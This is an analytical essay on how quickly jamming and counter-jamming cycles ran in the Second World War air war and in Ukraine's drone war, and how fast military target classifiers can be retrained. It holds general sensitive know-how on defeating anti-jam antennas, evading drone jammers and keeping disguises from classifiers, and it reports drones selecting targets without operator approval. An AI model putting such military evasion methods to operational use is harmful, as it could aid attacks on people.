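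O'Dell quotes a night-fighter diarist who found it nearly impossible to control the fighters that night. The RAF lost 3.7% of its bombers, compared with an average of 4.5% from August to December, but the lower figure comes from a single raid.

These jammers took a long time to prepare. The British first picked up transmissions from a German coastal radar in February 1941, 22 months before they used Mandrel. TracesOfWar's *Now It Can Be Told*, an Air Ministry account from 1946, credits Mandrel and Tinsel to the raid on Bruneval in February 1942, when British troops captured parts of a German radar. That is doubtful, because the captured radar was a Würzburg working at about 560 MHz, while Mandrel covered 90 to 120 MHz and Tinsel jammed voice radio.

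The same account calls both devices an immediate success. But *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of Canada's official air force history, describes Mandrel as only partly successful and Tinsel as so weak that the Germans could easily overcome it by increasing the power of the controller's signal.

Mandrel was harder to counter. A radar's aerial and circuits suit a particular range of frequencies, so a large change of frequency means altering every set. O'Dell describes a lengthy German programme to do this but does not say when it finished. The changes also meant that the British had to jam more frequencies. In 1944 each jamming Fortress of the RAF's No. 214 Squadron initially carried eight Mandrel transmitters, all tuned differently.

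In June 1945 the RAF tested what the Germans had learned by flying 11 mock raids against the intact German radar network in Denmark, with experienced German operators at the sets. The operators had learned to overcome Mandrel, but they still could not follow the bombers' advance properly, and they failed every time to tell a decoy raid from a real one. These trials are more direct evidence than loss rates, although they took place in daylight without night fighters, and the operators had just lost a war and may not have tried as hard as before.

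### Jamming the running commentary

After Hamburg, German controllers relied on a running commentary that fighters over a wide area could hear, which meant the British could hear it too.

The jammers first responded by changing how they used equipment they already had. Listening stations in England identified the frequency of the commentary and passed it to the bombers, which all tuned their Tinsel transmitters to it. Together, the transmitters could drown out a signal too strong for one to jam. The RAF first used this method, called Special Tinsel, over Mönchengladbach in late August 1943, about a month after the commentary began.

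Airborne Cigar took longer because it required new transmitters and German-speaking operators. An operator in a specially equipped Lancaster searched for the controllers' transmissions and could jam three frequencies at once. On its first raid, against Stuttgart on 7/8 October, the RAF lost only 1.2% of the bombers it sent. O'Dell credits this to Airborne Cigar and a diversionary raid, and notes that an earlier raid on Stuttgart had lost 5%. But the Government of Canada history gives a loss rate of 0.8% at Hagen on 1/2 October, before Airborne Cigar was in use. Both raids used small, all-Lancaster forces and finished quickly, which may explain the low losses equally well.

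In Corona, German speakers in England broadcast false orders on the controllers' frequencies to mislead the fighters rather than jam their communications. On the first night, 22/23 October, they tried to persuade the fighter crews that the target was Frankfurt. When a German controller lost his temper and swore, the voice from England announced that the Englishman was now swearing. The deception lasted only until bombs began to fall on Kassel, when the controllers recognised the real target and sent 193 fighters there. The RAF lost 43 of 569 bombers, or 7.6%.

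The British also prepared for changes the Germans had not yet made. Papers Past's *Bluff That Worked*, a 1945 newspaper report, describes one case from the earlier effort to mislead German pilots who asked for radio bearings. The British expected the Germans to switch to a female announcer, so they found an Englishwoman who had spent most of her life in Hamburg. The Germans eventually made the switch.

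The Germans also tried other channels. A forces radio station, Anne-Marie, played waltzes to send fighters to Munich and jazz to send them to Berlin. The British jammed it with a powerful transmitter, Dartboard, which Weapons and Warfare dates to December 1943. In January they added Drumstick, which sent meaningless Morse to disrupt orders sent in Morse. German crews could still get some messages through, but it took increasing effort. The latest night fighters carried an extra crew member to help with the equipment, and controllers sometimes had to guide them with searchlights and star shells.

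Within a single raid, a deception had to work for much less time. On 22/23 September 1943 the RAF sent 29 aircraft to Oldenburg as a decoy while more than 700 bombed Hanover, about eighty miles away. The decoy caused some confusion, but fighters reached Hanover in strength before the last bombers left. A week later, German controllers wrongly sent their fighters to Bremen while 352 bombers attacked Bochum. The guns at Bremen opened fire, and observers mistook flares from German fighters for British target markers. The RAF lost only 2.6% of the force.

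Jones noticed that the bombers at Bochum had finished in less than thirty minutes, before the controllers could recover. He recommended smaller, quicker raids rather than a search for perfect diversions. Harris preferred large forces because they could destroy a target in fewer raids, so the RAF still needed deceptions that lasted longer.

Even an exposed deception could be useful. On 17/18 August 1944 a feint towards Kiel drew German fighters into the air for nothing. The next night the real bombers flew over much the same area on their way to Bremen, and the Germans ignored them, thinking they were another feint.

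### How the British discovered SN-2

The British did not learn about SN-2, the night-fighter radar that the original chaff hardly affected, until July 1944. Most German night fighters had it by early that year, so the British were unaware of it for at least six months, and probably longer.

The RAF had found SN-2's predecessor, the Lichtenstein radar, by looking for it. In late 1942 it sent out an aircraft full of receivers as bait for a night fighter. The fighter attacked it 11 times and wounded nearly all the crew, but the operator kept listening and confirmed the radar's signals. No similar effort revealed SN-2. It worked at about 90 MHz, at the edge of the band that the Mandrel jammer covered, so listeners may have mistaken its signals for those of ground radars.

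The RAF did have one clue, a drop in contacts on Serrate, the receiver its night fighters used to home on Lichtenstein. Martin Streetly, a writer on electronic warfare, told the Royal Air Force Historical Society that No. 141 Squadron made 1,180 Serrate contacts in 233 sorties between June and September 1943, or about five per sortie. In all of July 1944 it made seven. Streetly places the German switch to SN-2 in June and July 1944, several months later than O'Dell does. Both could be right if many fighters carried both radars for a time. The drop was ambiguous, because a Serrate screen looked the same whether there were no fighters nearby or only fighters with a different radar.

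At 04.25 on 13 July 1944 a Junkers 88 night fighter landed at Woodbridge in Suffolk, almost out of fuel. Its pilot had been flying in the opposite direction to the one he intended and thought he was near Berlin. British specialists wrote their first report within three days, according to Aircrew Remembered's *German Ju 88 Lands at RAF Woodbridge*. They had identified the aircraft's SN-2 radar, found that it operated at about 90 MHz, and discovered a second device that homed on British radar.

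The RAF already had chaff long enough to work against SN-2, a folded type it had used in June to simulate invasion fleets on German coastal radars. O'Dell writes, without naming the night, that Bomber Command was dropping this chaff against SN-2 "within days" of the landing. The report of 16 July makes such a quick reply believable, but the exact interval is unconfirmed.

New equipment took much longer. Piperack, a jammer for SN-2, entered service in October, about three months after the landing. In January 1945, about six months after the landing, No. 157 Squadron first used a version of Serrate that could home on SN-2.

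The renewal time for chaff against the fighters' radar was therefore about six months. Its useful life was equally long, so it worked for roughly half the cycle. For nearly all of the renewal time, the British did not know that they needed a new variant.

From August 1944 to January 1945, Bomber Command lost only 1.3% of its aircraft on its main night raids. The new chaff was one reason. The Germans were also losing radar stations in France and Belgium, and were short of fuel and well-trained crews.

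### When British crews stopped transmitting

The second device on the Junkers was Flensburg, a receiver that let the pilot home on Monica, a small radar in the tail of British bombers. Monica beeped faster as an aircraft approached from behind, but other bombers in the stream constantly set it off, and O'Dell finds that it did not reduce losses. The RAF had introduced Monica in early 1943, and Weapons and Warfare dates Flensburg to November of that year.

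The RAF tested the captured receiver against Lancasters and found that it could detect Monica from up to 130 miles away. Harris immediately ordered crews to stop carrying Monica, which was meant to warn them of fighters but had been helping fighters find them for at least eight months. The order required no new technology, and the RAF could have given it in 1943 if it had known.

H2S, the bombers' navigation radar, was a harder problem because crews needed it. Stillion and Clark date the first German homing receivers to September 1943, but others give later dates for Naxos, the night fighters' receiver. O'Dell gives November, and Weapons and Warfare gives January 1944. Naxos could detect H2S from up to 60 miles away. German ground stations also used H2S signals to plot the bombers' course, at least once when the stream was only 40 miles from the British coast.

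Many bomber crews left H2S on for the whole flight, partly because Fishpond, an addition to H2S, warned them of aircraft approaching from below. As with Monica, getting the warning meant transmitting a signal that the fighters could follow. After the discovery at Woodbridge, Harris restricted the use of H2S but did not remove it.

The Germans later faced the same choice. From November 1944 some British night fighters carried Perfectos, which triggered the identification sets on German aircraft and homed on their replies. The Germans countered it by switching the sets off, but their controllers then couldn't tell which aircraft in the bomber stream were German. Some crews left theirs on, and on the night of 20/21 March 1945 a Mosquito crew picked up one of these signals, chased it for ten minutes and shot down a Messerschmitt 110.

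### Oboe

Oboe guided a few Pathfinder aircraft, which marked targets for the rest. Signals from one station in Britain kept the aircraft on an arc over the target, and signals from another told the crew when to release. Oboe was so accurate that some Germans suspected agents had planted homing beacons in the factories. The RAF first used it in December 1942, and German attempts to jam it had little success for the next year.

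In January 1944 the Germans brought down an Oboe Mosquito, learned how the system worked, and were jamming it effectively within a week. According to O'Dell, the share of bombs that hit the target fell from 90% to less than 25%. But the whole German effort took longer than a week. They had already been trying to jam Oboe without correctly understanding how it worked, and they could hardly have designed and built the network of ground transmitters they used in seven days.

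The British had long expected the Germans to jam Oboe and had two new versions ready that used much shorter wavelengths. They introduced these as soon as the jamming began and kept transmitting the old signal as a decoy, so the Germans spent more than six months jamming a signal that crews no longer needed.

Langerfeld had used a similar trick with the false X-Gerät beams. In both cases the jammers could hear a signal and interfere with it, but could not tell from it whether any bomber was using it. The Germans might have worked this out from the bombing, since Oboe remained accurate, with an average error of 680 yards in the months around the Normandy landings.

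### What determined the speed of a reply

Capturing equipment mainly sped up diagnosis. The Germans could then jam Oboe within a week because they already had transmitters, and the British could defeat SN-2 within days because they already had long chaff. The Germans took longer to respond to H2S after capturing a set because they still had to develop receivers for it.

Good intelligence could eliminate the delay between a new system and its countermeasure. In November 1939 an anonymous German source sent the British the Oslo report, a list of German weapons projects. It described a way to measure an aircraft's distance by radio. Jones guessed that Y-Gerät, the third German bombing system, would use this method with a single beam. His guess gave the British several months' warning, and he said they jammed Y-Gerät on the first night the Germans relied on it. Jones was describing his own success,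 and Price's findings about the earlier beams are a reason to treat his account with caution. But even a partly effective jammer could not have been ready that night without the warning.

By December 1942, Jones's staff had learned that the Germans knew about chaff. This removed the argument that using it would give them the idea, but the RAF did not drop any for another seven months.

Wrong diagnoses wasted effort on both sides. In late summer 1944 the RAF was convinced the Germans were jamming an older radar in its night fighters, and retuned every set in No. 100 Group, its electronic warfare force. The interference continued because the Germans had not been jamming the radar. That type was especially sensitive to chaff, so the RAF's own chaff is a likely cause. The group also lost some of the aircraft it sent to jam the radio control of V-2 rockets, which the rockets did not have.

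A commander might also hold back a working jammer to protect a source of information. On the first night of chaff, the RAF suspended its Tinsel jamming so that listeners could hear how the German controllers reacted. According to an article in an RAF journal, by 1944 the Allies were learning so much from decrypted messages between German ground stations that they allowed communications jamming only in exceptional circumstances. They still needed the jammers in case the land battle reached a critical stage.

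## How fast do jamming and counter-jamming move in Ukraine?

In Ukraine, a new radio frequency may protect a drone from jamming for only a few weeks, while drones controlled through a cable have been immune for more than two and a half years. Jammers there target radio links and satellite receivers rather than radars or target classifiers. A pilot flies a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera, and many shells, bombs and long-range drones steer by signals from navigation satellites. An enemy can jam these signals or spoof them by sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real.

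*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that exploits the way some Russian drones turn back when they lose their signal. The unit switches its jammer on and off to keep these drones circling until they run out of fuel. For a time it also sent a false command that made drones disconnect from their pilots and fall. After the unit set up a new jammer, Russian drones began taking longer routes to avoid its position.

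### Weeks or months?

Published estimates of the cycle range from days to a year, largely because people count different things:

- **Life of a radio setting.** Patt (2024), in *Too Critical to Fail*, his testimony to the US Congress, said a radio in Ukraine lasted about three months before its users had to reprogram or replace it.
- **Time to a first countermeasure.** Patt also said that a new weapon was at its best for only about two weeks.
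- **Time in service.** The researcher David Kirichenko wrote in The Strategist in 2025 that new technology had lasted about seven months in 2022, five or six in 2023, three or four in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025.
- **Time between new models.** Samuel Bendett, a drone expert quoted by CEPA, an American think tank, found that new drones and new defences against them appeared every two weeks to three months.
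- **Development time.** Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, gives four to six weeks for a major change to a long-range drone. Phachulia (2026), in *Innovation Under Fire*, writes of development cycles of weeks or even days.
- **Life of a whole class of drone.** UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, puts it at a year or less, counting the moves from reconnaissance quadcopters to radio-controlled attack drones and then to cable-controlled ones.

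These figures only approximate the useful life of a deception. Time in service, for example, also ends when a unit replaces a working radio with a better one. Only Kirichenko's figures show a trend, but he gives no source for them, and he told CEPA that the cycle typically took a few months and only sometimes a few weeks. Patt took his figures from Jack Watling, a land-warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London.

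### Satellite-guided shells and bombs

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. GPS signals come from satellites about 20,000 km away, so, like radar echoes, they are easy to drown out. According to Patt, 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later. Each hit then took about 17 shells, up from one or two. A confidential Ukrainian assessment, summarised from American press reports by the defence news site TurDef, describes a slower decline, from more than 50% early in 2023 to less than 10% over the next few months.

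The Russians needed six weeks to make jamming work against a new weapon. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported that Excalibur was ineffective and that Ukraine had stopped using some satellite-guided weapons altogether. By then, the jamming had gone without an effective counter for most of a year.

The dates are clearer for the GLSDB, a ground-launched, rocket-boosted glide bomb with a range of 161 km. Reuters' *Ukraine's long-range glide bomb blunted by Russian jamming* (2024) reported on 24 May 2024 that many of the bombs were missing their targets. By 14 March 2025, according to Reuters' *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (2025), engineers had modified the weapon, partly by reinforcing its internal connections. Testers had fired 19, and the bombs were about to return to the front. The jamming therefore remained useful for at least 294 days, longer than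 the British took to move Gee to a new frequency.

Russian glide bombs carry a kit with wings and a satellite receiver. In early 2024, Russian engineers gave the kit an eight-element antenna to protect the receiver from jamming. The antenna compares the signals that reach its elements and cancels those from the direction of a jammer. An antenna with N elements can cancel signals from at most N − 1 directions, so eight jammers spread around a target should defeat this one.

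Night Watch, a Ukrainian team that builds jammers, put "eight-fold" jamming around cities and power substations, according to Trench Art's *To Deflect Russia's 'Miracle' Glide-Bombs, a Ukrainian Team Invented a New Jammer*. Front-line troops could not surround themselves with jammers because the Russians held the ground opposite them, so the team built them a jammer that works from one side. The team's leader claims that bombing stopped in one area of Kharkiv region within a week of the jammer's arrival.

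That is the maker's own account, but the head of Ukraine's armed forces, Oleksandr Syrskyi, also confirmed in 2025 that jamming was diverting Russian bombs, according to Euromaidan Press' *Constant contest*. The Russians then fitted larger antennas. Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Equipping Aerial Bombs with 12-Channel Kometa Antennas* describes 12-element kits with production marks from April 2025, more than a year after the eight-element version. A Russian Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design, had already carried a 16-element antenna in January, so the delay was probably in producing and fitting the bombs' antennas, not in inventing them. Russian media revealed a 24-element version in July 2025, according to Army Recognition's *Russian Next-Gen Kometa Module Could Extend UMPK-PD Glide Bomb Strikes Deeper*.

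### Radio links that change frequency

Drone makers can often change a radio link much faster than engineers can rebuild a bomb. Most of the small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilots wear video goggles. Molloy found that in 2023 their control links mainly used the 868 and 915 MHz bands. By 2024–25 the links were spread between 300 and 1,200 MHz.

A jammer has to fill 47 MHz to cover everything between the two old bands. The new range is 19 times as wide, so a jammer that spreads the same power evenly across it puts only a nineteenth as much noise on each frequency. The jamming side therefore needs more jammers, but Molloy reports that it has too few and that they don't cover enough of the front.

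The drones have since moved to other frequencies. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, said in Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) that a fifth of the Russian drones in one sector used 400–490 MHz, 30% used 720–1,020 MHz, and the rest used 2.1–2.3 GHz. Some could change frequency in flight. In June 2026 RBC-Ukraine described Russian drones that sent video at 3.3 GHz instead of the usual 5.8 GHz, and predicted a "window of effectiveness" until Ukrainian jammers caught up. That month Beskrestnov also found video from the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, at 4.1–4.5 GHz, where most detectors work badly or not at all, according to Ukrinform's *Russian forces begin using Molnia drones*.

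Long-range drones followed a similar course. The Russians had fitted some with radio modems that relay signals between drones, at first in a single band, 1,300–1,500 MHz. In November 2025, *Russian Shahed and Gerbera drones form radio network for real-time control* (Haladei, 2025) reported modems in other bands. In 2026, UNN's *New operating range of MESH modems 3900-4100 MHz recorded on Russian UAVs* reported modems at 3,900–4,100 MHz. Much of this chronology depends on Beskrestnov, who examines captured drones. His dates are when he reported each change, which the Russians may have made weeks earlier.

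Much of the speed comes from software. In a software-defined radio, a program does the tuning and decoding that fixed circuits once did, so engineers can change a signal by updating the program. Ukrainian developers have built similar flexibility from cheap hobby parts. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes control links that warn the pilot of jamming, switch channels automatically and let the user set new frequencies. A unit can copy such software to all its drones.

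Software cannot change the length of an antenna, however. A half-wave antenna for 915 MHz is about 16 cm long, and one for 3.3 GHz is about 4.5 cm. According to RBC-Ukraine, existing jammers could not block the new video link because their antennas and noise generators were built for other wavelengths. Changing frequency within a band that jammers already cover may therefore work for days, while moving outside that band works until someone makes and distributes new jammers.

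The Russians also tried a link that Ukraine could not easily jam. In early November 2025 they began fitting Molniya drones with terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, reports that by January the terminals let them hit vehicles up to 100 km behind the front. On 1 February SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine, so Ukraine did not have to build a countermeasure itself. The long-range strikes soon became less effective, about three months after the first Starlink-equipped drones appeared.

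### Local workshops and distant factories

According to Patt, units that could reprogram their own drones achieved about 50% "efficiency", while those that depended on companies and longer supply chains struggled to reach 20%. He does not define efficiency, and units with programmers may also have had better pilots. Still, a unit that has to send its drones back to a factory will lose time whenever the enemy changes frequency.

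Ukraine has many small suppliers close to the front. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, counted 41 new aircraft and drone companies in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024. Domestic factories make more than 90% of the drones Ukraine uses, according to a 2026 article by CEPA. Euronews (2026) reports that Ukrainian teams now take weeks rather than months to go from design to deployment.

Official approval can cancel out these advantages. Kirichenko describes a mobile drone repair workshop that waited nine months for a certificate, even though its inventors had written the criteria. Night Watch's one-sided jammer faced three months of tests, but the general staff ordered it into combat the same day. The many small companies have also left Ukraine with what Kirichenko calls a "zoo" of incompatible systems, so a fix for one drone may not work on another.

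### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass thread about as thick as a hair as it flies. The pilot's commands and the drone's video travel through the thread as light. Molloy dates the first documented Russian example to 7 March 2024 and says Ukrainians copied it a week later.

One of Molloy's interviewees had already built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 m of cable cost $1,000, so 20 km would have cost $40,000. The drones became practical only when factories began to produce much more fibre in 2024 and 2025. Their range grew from about 7 km in early spring 2025 to about 20 km that summer, according to ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025). Molloy cites cases of 40–50 km in 2026.

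In spring 2025 a Russian unit used fibre-optic drones to destroy or damage hundreds of vehicles within a few weeks in Kursk region, where Ukrainian troops were running short of supplies and had to retreat. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* treats this as the turning point, after jamming, guns and nets had blunted Russian drone attacks. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic models have risen from about a fifth of the Ukrainian National Guard's drones to 70%. Russian jammers can therefore affect at most 30% of the Guard's drones. On 19 November 2026 Beskrestnov warned that Russia was using more fibre-optic Molniyas, which jammers still could not stop, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

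Controlling drones by cable has worked against jamming for more than 32 months because it removes the radio link that jammers attack. A drone that switches to a new frequency still has to listen for a radio signal, so the other side can find that frequency and transmit on it. A drone on a cable doesn't receive its commands by radio, so jammers can't block them by changing power, frequency or software. The jammers' renewal time is still running and may never end.

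The defenders have had to turn to physical methods, such as shooting at the drones with shotguns and hanging nets over roads. Chapple's *'Smart Barbed Wire'* describes a fence-like device that Ukraine began using in autumn 2026 to snag and cut the drones' cables. These methods spread more slowly than a new jammer setting because each net or fence protects only the place where it is installed.

Jamming still has some value because pilots also use radio-controlled drones, which avoid the drawbacks of fibre-optic cable. The spool adds weight that could have gone to explosives, and the thread can catch on trees. Russian drones had to fly slowly through the woods in Kursk, which made them easier to shoot. One of Molloy's interviewees described sending a drone to destroy the enemy's jamming station before the others followed, and ISW reports that Russian pilots use fibre-optic drones for that first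 strike.

### From jamming to onboard recognition

A drone can also do without a radio link if it can steer itself. A drone flying at 60 km/h that loses its link 500 m from a truck needs another 30 seconds to reach the truck. If the truck is moving, the drone's software has to find it in the camera image and follow it rather than hold a fixed course.

Both sides have worked since at least mid-2023 on software that can guide a drone to its target without a link to the pilot. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) attributes the Ukrainian effort to Russian jamming, which was cutting pilots' links to their drones before the drones reached their targets. In the simplest version, the pilot chooses the target and the software locks on to that part of the image without needing to identify the object.

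Early target-locking software was unreliable. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets from 500 m and that the software had trouble following moving ones. Locking on also did not help when Russian jammers along the front line cut a drone's link soon after launch, before the pilot had found a target. Both armies turned to fibre-optic drones while the software improved.

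If a drone loses its link that early, it has to find a target by itself, which requires a target classifier. In May 2025, according to ISW, Russian forces were testing drones that reportedly detected, classified and selected targets without an operator's approval. By June 2026, Euromaidan Press reported, a growing share of Ukrainian strike drones could lock on without a live connection. A $1.5 million Russian jammer built to block Starlink could not stop them at that stage of the flight. Defenders could still shoot at such a drone, but to deceive it they had to change what its camera saw.

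## How long does it take to retrain and redeploy a target classifier?

In the best-documented case, a 2023 exercise, engineers working for the US Navy cut the time needed to update a target classifier that recognises mines from about six months to less than a week. That figure probably excludes the time people need to notice that the classifier is missing something. Ukraine trains classifiers on millions of battlefield pictures, but its defence ministry has given no comparable figure.

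### Project AMMO

The Navy's AMMO project (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) updates the classifiers that pick out mines in sonar and camera images from underwater drones. The Navy used to update this software only when it serviced the drones, according to *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post by Domino Data Lab, one of the project's contractors.

The Navy runs the project with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. ExecutiveBiz reports that in autumn 2022 DIU hired five companies to build tools that monitor, retrain and deliver the models. Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory build the classifiers. A year later the Navy tried the tools in an exercise. Commander Eli Ford, a Navy programme manager, said participants collected sensor data, trained new models on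 a wider range of threats and sent the updated versions back to the operators.

Published figures for how long an update takes differ. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports DIU's announcement of the result, and Major Nick Ksiazek, the project's leader, gave Bloomberg a figure. Domino Data Lab gave its own figures in a 2024 press release and a later case study, *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*.

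| Who gave the figure | When | Task | Old time | New time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIU | June 2024 | Updating a model | 6 months | A few days (97% less) |
| Ksiazek, DIU | 2024 | Deploying a model | 6 months | Less than one week |
| Domino | June 2024 | Retraining | 12 months | Two weeks |
| Domino | June 2024 | Deploying | 6 months | Two weeks |
| Domino | By August 2026 | Retraining | 12 months | Six days |
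| Domino | By August 2026 | Deploying | 6 months | Six days |

"A few days", "less than one week" and "six days" are probably the same result, since a 97% cut from six months leaves about five and a half days. Two weeks would be a cut of only 92%. Domino published the two-week figure on the same day as DIU's announcement, so it can't be an older result that DIU had since improved on. Domino may have allowed for routine work by three separate contractor teams, while DIU described one exercise. When Domino changed two weeks to six days, it kept the rest of the sentence almost word for word and mentioned no new test. The case study also credits Ford with a remark that the press release had credited to DIU's director, so DIU's figures are safer to use.

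It is also unclear whether retraining and deployment happen one after the other. If they do, Domino's later figures add up to 12 days and its earlier ones to four weeks. But Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, seems to have meant a single cycle when he told Reuters that the Navy could prepare drones trained on Russian mines to find Iranian ones "in a week rather than a year" (Stone, 2026, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*). The same ambiguity affects the old times, which add up to 18 months in Domino's figures, while Stone writes that an update for new mines took up to six months. The evidence supports about a week for one update under exercise conditions, and perhaps as much as a month in ordinary use.

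These times do not measure how long a disguised mine would stay useful, because DIU's published result does not show how much accuracy the update restored. The people in the exercise also expected to update their models and did not have to work out why the drones had stopped finding mines.

The Navy has since put much more money into the project. DIU's first contracts with the five companies had a ceiling of $7.5 million. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported the next award. Stone confirms that the Navy gave Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million in late April 2026, when it was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. The contract shows that the Navy values the tools, but it is not new evidence that they can be updated in days. Stone's only source for that claim is Domino, and a Navy spokesman was not immediately able to comment.

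### Noticing a missed mine

Suppose an underwater drone passes over a type of mine that wasn't in its classifier's training images. The drone's side-scan sonar, which uses sound echoes to build a picture of the seabed on either side of it, records the mine clearly. The classifier gives the mine a score of 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5, and discards it.

The crew first has to get the picture from the underwater drone. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so they usually have to wait until the drone surfaces or returns. For a mission of several hours, the wait is less than a day.

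Sailors used to go through the footage to tell explosives from fish traps. Software now does most of that work, and sailors review the images it sends them. Alex Campbell of DIU told Bloomberg that the Navy's missions now need ten fewer sailors and are two days shorter. But if sailors see only the images the software picks out, they won't catch a mine it misses.

Analysts could check a random sample of the images the classifier rejects. If they check one image in 100 and the disguised mine appears in ten of the rejected images, they have about a 10% chance of seeing it. If it appears in 100, the chance rises to 63%. A disguise the enemy uses widely is therefore much easier to discover than one it uses a few times.

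The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO* describes a tool that groups similar data so that developers can identify new targets faster. Such tools typically turn each image into a list of numbers and group images with similar lists. An analyst might then notice a cluster of odd objects with scores just below the threshold, though a single odd object is still easy to overlook.

On the Ukrainian front, many more people watch the pictures as they arrive. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews, found that several operators could watch one drone's video and log what they saw. An operator who sees a tank without a box around it knows within seconds that the classifier missed it. But this works only while the drone has a video link. A drone that hunts for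 targets by itself after losing its link sends back nothing, so its misses may stay unknown.

No published AMMO figure gives the time needed to notice a miss or recover the data separately from the rest of the update. These steps can be slow even when the problem is more obvious, as with GEE, where they took the Germans about eleven weeks.

### Finding enough examples

Engineers can rarely retrain a classifier on a single image. Todd Humphreys estimates that retraining one to handle a new paint scheme, such as the stripes on Russian trucks, would require thousands of images of painted vehicles, according to the UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*. But Stein and colleagues used only 24 images per vehicle class in their experiments, and CSIS found that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because they can retrain them quickly.

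The time needed to collect training pictures depends on how often the target appears. If each sighting yields 20 usable pictures, 2,000 pictures require 100 sightings. Drones over a busy road might collect those in a few days. A mine-hunting unit might find a new type of mine only twice in a campaign, in which case more computing power would make little difference. The enemy can also keep a disguise rare by saving it for an important operation.

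The clearest figure for this stage comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train on, then updates all the stations remotely. Zvook covers about 20,000 square km, so many stations may hear the same new drone, an advantage few camera crews have.

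Someone also has to label the examples. For a camera image, this usually means drawing a box around each object and naming it. At one minute per picture, 2,000 pictures take about 33 hours, or about a day for four people. Large archives take much longer. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will train models on 500,000 hours of drone video from the war. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to watch it all once.

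Software can suggest labels for people to correct, and Ukraine's defence ministry developed models to do this. Such models save the most time on familiar objects. A model that does not recognise a disguised vehicle cannot suggest a label for it, so people have to find and label the first examples themselves.

### Retraining without losing old targets

The computing can be quick. If a processor handles 100 images a second, a training program that goes through 5,000 images 100 times finishes in 83 minutes. Trying ten different settings one after another would take about 14 hours.

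Rushing the retraining makes it more likely that the classifier will get worse at recognising objects it already handled well. A classifier uses largely the same internal numbers to recognise every object, so adjusting them for a new mine also changes the scores of old mines, rocks and fish traps. If engineers train it only on pictures of the new mine, it may stop recognising older ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To reduce this risk, they usually mix old examples with the new, which makes training longer, and then test the new version on all the old targets.

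A small test can fail to show that retraining has made a classifier worse at finding an old type of mine. A classifier that finds 90% of that type will usually score between 84% and 96% on a test of 100 images, so the test may not reveal a fall in its true rate to 85%. With 1,000 images, the 84% to 96% range narrows to between 88% and 92%, and the fall becomes much easier to see. The Navy may not have 1,000 images of a rare type of mine.

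Detecting rare but serious mistakes requires even larger tests. CSIS describes ZIR, a Ukrainian module that lets a strike drone detect targets. Its classifier distinguishes infantry, tanks and military equipment from civilian cars and minivans. To be 95% confident that it mistakes fewer than one minivan in 1,000 for a military vehicle, testers need it to classify about 3,000 pictures of minivans without making that mistake once. They can reuse the pictures to test later updates, so the first test takes the most preparation.

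The ministry's Avengers team, which builds classifiers for drone footage, keeps its test images separate from its training images. CSIS reports that a test for one type of tank includes tanks in other colours, under camouflage, among bushes and beneath anti-drone nets. This is a good check against disguises the team already knows, but it is little help in predicting how a new version will handle a disguise that nobody has photographed yet.

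A classifier may also improve in one place and get worse in another. Ksiazek told Bloomberg that recognising an object on sand is different from recognising it among rocks or debris. *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a US Navy SBIR call for research proposals, similarly warns that marine life and clutter in coastal waters confuse models made for plainer seabeds. A classifier retrained on images from the Strait of Hormuz therefore needs another test before the Navy uses it off Hawaii.

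The Avengers team avoids part of this problem by building many small models, each for a particular kind of footage. CSIS reports that these can be much more accurate than one general model. Retraining one model cannot harm the others. But if the Russians introduce a new disguise everywhere, the team may have to retrain and test every model.

CSIS does not give a time for testing, and DIU's six-month and few-day figures do not show how much of the update time goes to testing. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* reports more than 550 tests in the first year of Iron Range, a Ukrainian proving ground for manufacturers. That count covers new defence products in general and does not indicate how long each maker waited.

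### Installing the new version

The computer on a drone is much smaller than the one that trained the classifier, so engineers have to shrink the model. They commonly store each internal number in 8 bits instead of 32, which cuts the file size to a quarter. They also translate the program for the drone's chip. Rounding the numbers changes the scores slightly, so a mine that scored 0.51 in the laboratory may score 0.49 on the drone. Engineers therefore need to repeat at least some of the tests on the real hardware.

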